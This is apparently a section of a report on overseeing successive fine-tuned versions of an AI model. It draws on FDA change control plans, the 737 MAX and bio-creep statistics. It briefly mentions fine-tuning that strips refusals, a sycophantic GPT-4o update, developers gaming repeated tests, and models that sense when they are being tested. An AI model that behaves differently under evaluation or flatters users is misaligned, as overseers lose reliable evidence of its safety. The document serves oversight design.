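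Since the Commission's guidelines count B as the same model as A, the developer would probably not write a new report for B but would have to decide whether A's report needs updating. If fine-tuning has materially changed the model's abilities or tendencies in a way that undermines the case for A, the developer must finish the update and the assessment behind it before releasing B. The developer needs much the same comparison of B with A to find out whether fine-tuning has had this effect.

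B has the same users, tools and permissions as A, so the developer has little reason to foresee a new way for someone to make a chemical weapon with B's help. Promising refunds that the company doesn't owe is a new kind of harm, but it doesn't count under the code because it isn't systemic. The code is therefore narrower than the nuclear questions, under which the developer would have had to take B back to the regulator because of the refunds.

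B will probably also pass the chemistry benchmarks. It learns no chemistry from the support dialogues, and rounding the weights is more likely to reduce its abilities slightly than to increase them. If B does score higher, the developer should first check whether it refuses fewer questions. Suppose A refuses five of 100 questions because they sound dangerous, while B answers all five and gets four right. B's score would then rise by four points because its behaviour changed, although it knows no more chemistry than A.

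The condition about known differences is the hardest for B to meet. The agents in the support dialogues never refuse a customer, and the paired test did not rule out a real increase in harmful answers. The developer can therefore reasonably foresee that B will refuse less often.

As in the earlier review of C1, whether that materially increases the risk depends on how the testers evaluated A. If even copies of A fine-tuned to help with the task failed at it, B could qualify after a short confirmatory test. Skipping a new outside evaluation would also be defensible, because the testers would already have studied models more willing to help than B. If the testers only asked the ordinary version of A for help, B should not qualify.

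Anthropic's exception for small patches leads to a similar result. B's fine-tuning used 60 million tokens. If A's used 50 billion, and each token took about the same amount of computation, B's fine-tuning took about 0.12% as much computation as A's, far below the 5% limit. But fine-tuning on much less data, only ten examples, removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic also required "good reason to expect no substantial changes" in the relevant behaviour, which B's developer doesn't have. B would therefore need at least a short audit like the one for Opus 4.1.

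Under the railway rules, a company that can't show that a deviation is as safe as the reference can add a safety measure for that deviation. The EU clause has no such option. For B, the measure could be a better filter, which would keep the number of harmful answers reaching users within A's limit even though B misses C2.

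## Approving changes in advance and limiting their accumulation

B is unlikely to be the last version. Suppose the developer repairs B, the assessor approves it, and the developer then wants to release monthly updates trained on the latest support dialogues. Each update would need most of the tests in B's plan and a new decision from the assessor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a list of future changes and the tests that each change must pass. This saves a lot of reviewing, but many small changes can still add up to a large one that nobody has approved.

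### Predetermined change control plans

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A significant change normally requires a new submission. In December 2022 Congress created an exception that lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission.

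The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also covers how often the manufacturer will make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria for each change.
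3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan could cover retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a particular group of patients, but the device's intended use must stay the same.

The current edition of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding, but the underlying law is. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, proposes a policy for medical devices in general.

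Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers called this a missed opportunity but could not identify what was preventing wider use.

### Updating a lung-scan device under a plan

Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. An FDA clearance letter (2025) covers a plan for three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age. Each update must at least be non-inferior.

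*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under this plan. Version 2 adds age, sex and a measure of lung capacity as inputs, and the device uses version 1 when a patient's file lacks them. The research team, which included Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original approval study. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the device detects, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly does not flag, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 easily met the margin of 10 points.

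That margin is generous. If sensitivity started at 41%, a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the device used to detect, and three such losses in a row would leave a sensitivity of 11%. But the plan also requires each update to meet the original targets, including a sensitivity above 30%, and this fixed minimum does more than the margin to prevent a long decline.

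The weaknesses of the first approval also carry over to the update. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA disagreed with the study's main success criteria, found only a "small probable benefit", warned that scans from 2005 to 2018 might not represent modern ones, and required another study after release. Testing version 2 on the same 300 patients cannot remove these doubts. If Imvaria keeps using this test set, it may also end up choosing versions that happen to suit those patients.

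### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it for the first conformity assessment, it does not count as a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment.

The Act gives much less detail than the FDA. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that no EU instrument yet sets up an equivalent of the FDA's procedure. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would introduce change plans like the FDA's. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* cautions that these plans would help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and that manufacturers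 of innovative devices often cannot anticipate them.

A provider could satisfy Article 43(4) by proving in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that such proofs will be possible soon. They argue that people generally can't anticipate how a deep learning model will change until they have seen the new data.

This objection is strong when a developer promises how future versions will behave, but weaker when it promises that they will pass certain tests, as in Fibresolve's plan. The developer then doesn't have to predict the result of training, because it can train the model, test it and discard it if it fails. The objection still applies to everything the tests don't measure. If OpenAI had written a plan around its release tests in early 2025, the sycophantic GPT-4o update could have met it.

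### A plan for B's monthly updates

B's developer could propose a plan like this:

| Part of the plan | Commitment | How the assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | At most 20,000 dialogues per update, all from the company's own support desk and none written by an AI model | Hashes and samples of the dataset, though samples may not reveal who wrote a dialogue |
| Training | Start from A's weights each time, with the same settings as for B | Training logs, or a repeat of the training, which should give a similar model but not identical weights |
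| Tests | Repeat B's test plan, with new harmful requests that the assessor writes for each update | The assessor keeps the requests secret and runs them |
| Margins | Meet all four claims, and be at most 0.1 percentage points worse than A on C2 | The test results |
| Failed attempts | Report every version that the developer tested, including those it discarded | Server logs, if the developer cannot alter them |
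| Limits of the plan | Seek a new approval for any new tool, group of users or base model | The change record |

The developer fine-tunes A each time, not the latest fine-tuned model, so changes to the weights do not accumulate. The dialogues can still get worse over time, for example if the support staff start copying answers from B.

The assessor can enforce the tests and margins most easily, because a version either meets the required numbers or doesn't. The rules on data and failed attempts depend on records the developer keeps, so they need audits. A promise to "look out for unexpected problems" is worth including but almost impossible to enforce, because nobody outside can tell how hard the developer looked. A promise that training will change only support skills is worse, because the developer can't know whether it can keep that promise.

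Somebody also needs the power to act when the developer breaks the plan. The FDA can take a device off the market. An assessor hired by the developer can only withdraw its approval, which has little effect unless a law or the developer's customers require the approval.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an approval can become outdated as a design changes. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 by amending the same type certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

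The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. This made the nose tend to pitch up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose back down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it activated without the g-force condition and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A wrong reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to trigger it, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it, as happened in both crashes.

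The hazard assessments did not keep up with changes to the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel that the FAA convened, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that Boeing had not updated them as the design changed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption did not reproduce the faulty sensor, which also set off several other warnings in the real flights.

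The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the new version of MCAS, while key certification engineers said they did not. The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) describes Boeing meeting notes from 2013 that record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Any system that reviews new things more strictly than old ones gives companies an incentive to present new things as old, and an AI developer could call a new model an update for the same reason.

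The FAA also used an exception in the changed product rule to let the MAX keep its predecessor's crew-alerting system, which did not meet all the current requirements. The review panel recommended that the authorities evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft instead of concentrating on the changed parts.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can operate flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to revise the changed product rule in line with the panel's recommendation. Another section required new airliners to have a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from this requirement but required extra safety features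 on them. A 2024 FAA rule made the agency's standards for assessing system failures more consistent across an airliner's systems.

B's developer could make a similar mistake without adding any new function. Suppose it tests a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, then trains the model further because customers find its answers too stiff. The tested model and the one on sale would both be called B, but their weights would differ. The hash in the test report would reveal this if somebody compared it with the hash of the released file.

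### Chains of medical devices

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 1,195 of 1,247 listed AI devices (96%) took this route. The new device can then serve as a predicate for the next, so a chain of predicates can grow for decades.

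Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*. The artificial hip, which its maker recalled in 2010, descended from 95 devices going back more than five decades. Some of these had gone out of use because they failed too often.

Devices also seem more likely to be recalled if their predicates were recalled. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied devices with Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall.

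The figures are a good reason to check whether a reference is still considered safe. The European railway rules require this check, because a reference system must still qualify for approval. The figures don't prove that relying on a predicate causes the fault. Similar devices may fail for similar reasons, and a pump that keeps a patient alive is more likely to have a serious recall than a thermometer, whatever its predicate.

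The law on predetermined change control plans limits how these chains can grow. If a predicate has changed under its plan, a manufacturer must compare its new device with the version from before those changes. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission, though the FDA does not intend to review the earlier changes again at that point.

### Bio-creep

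Statisticians who work on drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. Each new drug passes a trial showing that it is not much worse than the previous one, but after several trials the latest drug may be much worse than the first.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) used simulations to test whether automatic approval of AI updates would have the same problem. The simulated device classified patients, and an update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and was no more than 5 points worse on the other.

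They compared six policies. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version in two of their simulations:

| Policy | Which updates it approves | Proposals gradually get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately get worse and better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | All | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | Those acceptable compared with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
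| Baseline | Those acceptable compared with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Those acceptable compared with every version approved so far, with a cap on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As for BAC, but real improvements allow more tests | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset allowed the updates because each one was within the margin, and the device lost about 7 points of sensitivity.

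In the second simulation, the original version was weak and the early updates were much better. Baseline then approved later updates that were worse than the current version, because they were still better than the original. Comparing each update with the original stopped the device from becoming worse than it was at the start, but did little to preserve the improvements made since.

BAC did well in both simulations because it compares each proposal with all the versions approved so far, starting with the oldest. It also limits the number of wrong approvals caused by chance. Reset and Baseline ran every test at the 5% level, so a developer who kept proposing bad updates would eventually get one approved. BAC has a total error allowance, set at 20% over 15 rounds in these simulations. Each proposal uses up part of the allowance, and the developer gets that part back once the test is old enough.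 If the developer proposes one update per round, each test can use only a little over 1%. BABR increases the allowance when the developer proves that a version is better than the previous benchmark.

These controls slow good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole simulation under BAC and 79.0% under the policy of approving everything.

The controls also depend on stable conditions. In another simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing. BAC approved updates that looked better only for a while, and the device ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes the same limitation in earlier methods, which control errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. This is a serious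 problem for language models, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and uses.

### Ten small steps

The same thing could happen to C2. Suppose A's rate of harmful compliance is 0.2%, and each update may be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the version before it. After ten updates the rate could be

0.2% + 10 × 0.1% = 1.2%,

six times the original. With a filter that misses 5% of harmful answers, 60 in 100,000 harmful requests would end with a harmful answer reaching the user, instead of 10. The limit in A's safety case is 15.

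This is the worst case the margins allow, and the developer is unlikely to reach it. With 23,500 requests per test and the rate of disagreement assumed earlier, a version passes only if the measured worsening is below about 0.03 points. A version that is truly 0.1 points worse would pass only 2.5% of the time, but one that is 0.03 points worse would pass about half the time. Ten updates of that smaller size would bring the rate to 0.5%, which still exceeds the 0.3% limit in C2. A developer that trains several candidates each month and releases whichever one passes could reach that rate quite easily.

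### Fixed references, budgets and new baselines

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with A instead of with last month's version. The rate can then exceed 0.3% only if a test gives the wrong result. The developer has to keep A's weights so that it can run both models on the same tests.

Repeated testing still makes it more likely that a bad version will pass. If each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a version exactly 0.1 points worse than A, the chance that at least one of ten such versions in a row would pass is about 22%. Reducing the chance per test to 0.25% would keep the total at about 2.5%, but each test would then need about 40,000 requests instead of 23,500.

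Afdideh and colleagues built software that decides whether to release retrained medical models by comparing each one with a fixed reference. In their trial of models that predict sepsis, the reference was the first model, which had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and later models could score up to 1.5 points lower. One update scored 70.2%, which was above the safety floor of 65% but 2.1 points below the reference, so the system sent it to clinicians for review. The system approved the next update at 69.7%, which seems hard to reconcile with the 1.5-point tolerance.

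B's developer should also compare each update with the best version approved so far, to avoid the weakness of Feng and colleagues' Baseline policy. If one update brings the rate down to 0.05%, a later one at 0.25% would still be close enough to A but would give up most of the progress. The assessor might accept that loss in exchange for some other benefit, but should be aware of it when deciding.

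A total budget limits how much the model may worsen over the whole series of updates. If the developer divides a budget of 0.1 points equally among ten updates, each has a margin of 0.01 points. Proving that an update is within that margin of its predecessor would take about 2.4 million requests, 100 times as many as before. Measuring the total loss since A directly takes far fewer requests and is the same as using a fixed reference.

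A budget is more useful for adding up losses in different parts of the safety case. If the model produces harmful answers at a rate of 0.25% and the filter misses 6% of them, the combined rate is 15 in 100,000, exactly the limit. To loosen the filter further, the developer must first reduce the model's rate. Without a shared budget, the people responsible for C2 and C3 could each accept a small loss and together exceed the limit.

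Neither remedy helps if A was unsafe to begin with or if the old tests have stopped measuring the right things. In either case, the assessor needs to re-baseline, which means replacing the old baseline with a full new assessment. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and an automatic policy approves updates in between. They suggest this because their methods cannot control errors indefinitely without making approvals much slower.

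The new assessment has to use current tests and absolute limits. If the assessor accepts the latest version because it is no worse than the old baseline, the margin restarts from a lower level, which hides the earlier losses. The assessor should also look for problems that the original claims didn't cover, such as the false promises of refunds.

A fixed schedule is easy to enforce and hard for a developer to argue with, but a model can change a great deal between two dates. B's plan could therefore require a new baseline every year, and earlier if any of these happens:

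- The developer moves to a new base model.
- An update scores above the maximum on the security tasks in the contract for C4.
- An update suspects that it is being tested much more often than A did.
- Somebody discovers that one of A's original claims was false.

In the last case, every update that relied on that claim loses its support at the same time. B's developer could act faster than the six months the EU code allows if the plan named a fallback in advance. The fallback can't be A or any update that shares the fault. It might have to be an older model with fewer abilities, or no model at all until the new assessment is finished.
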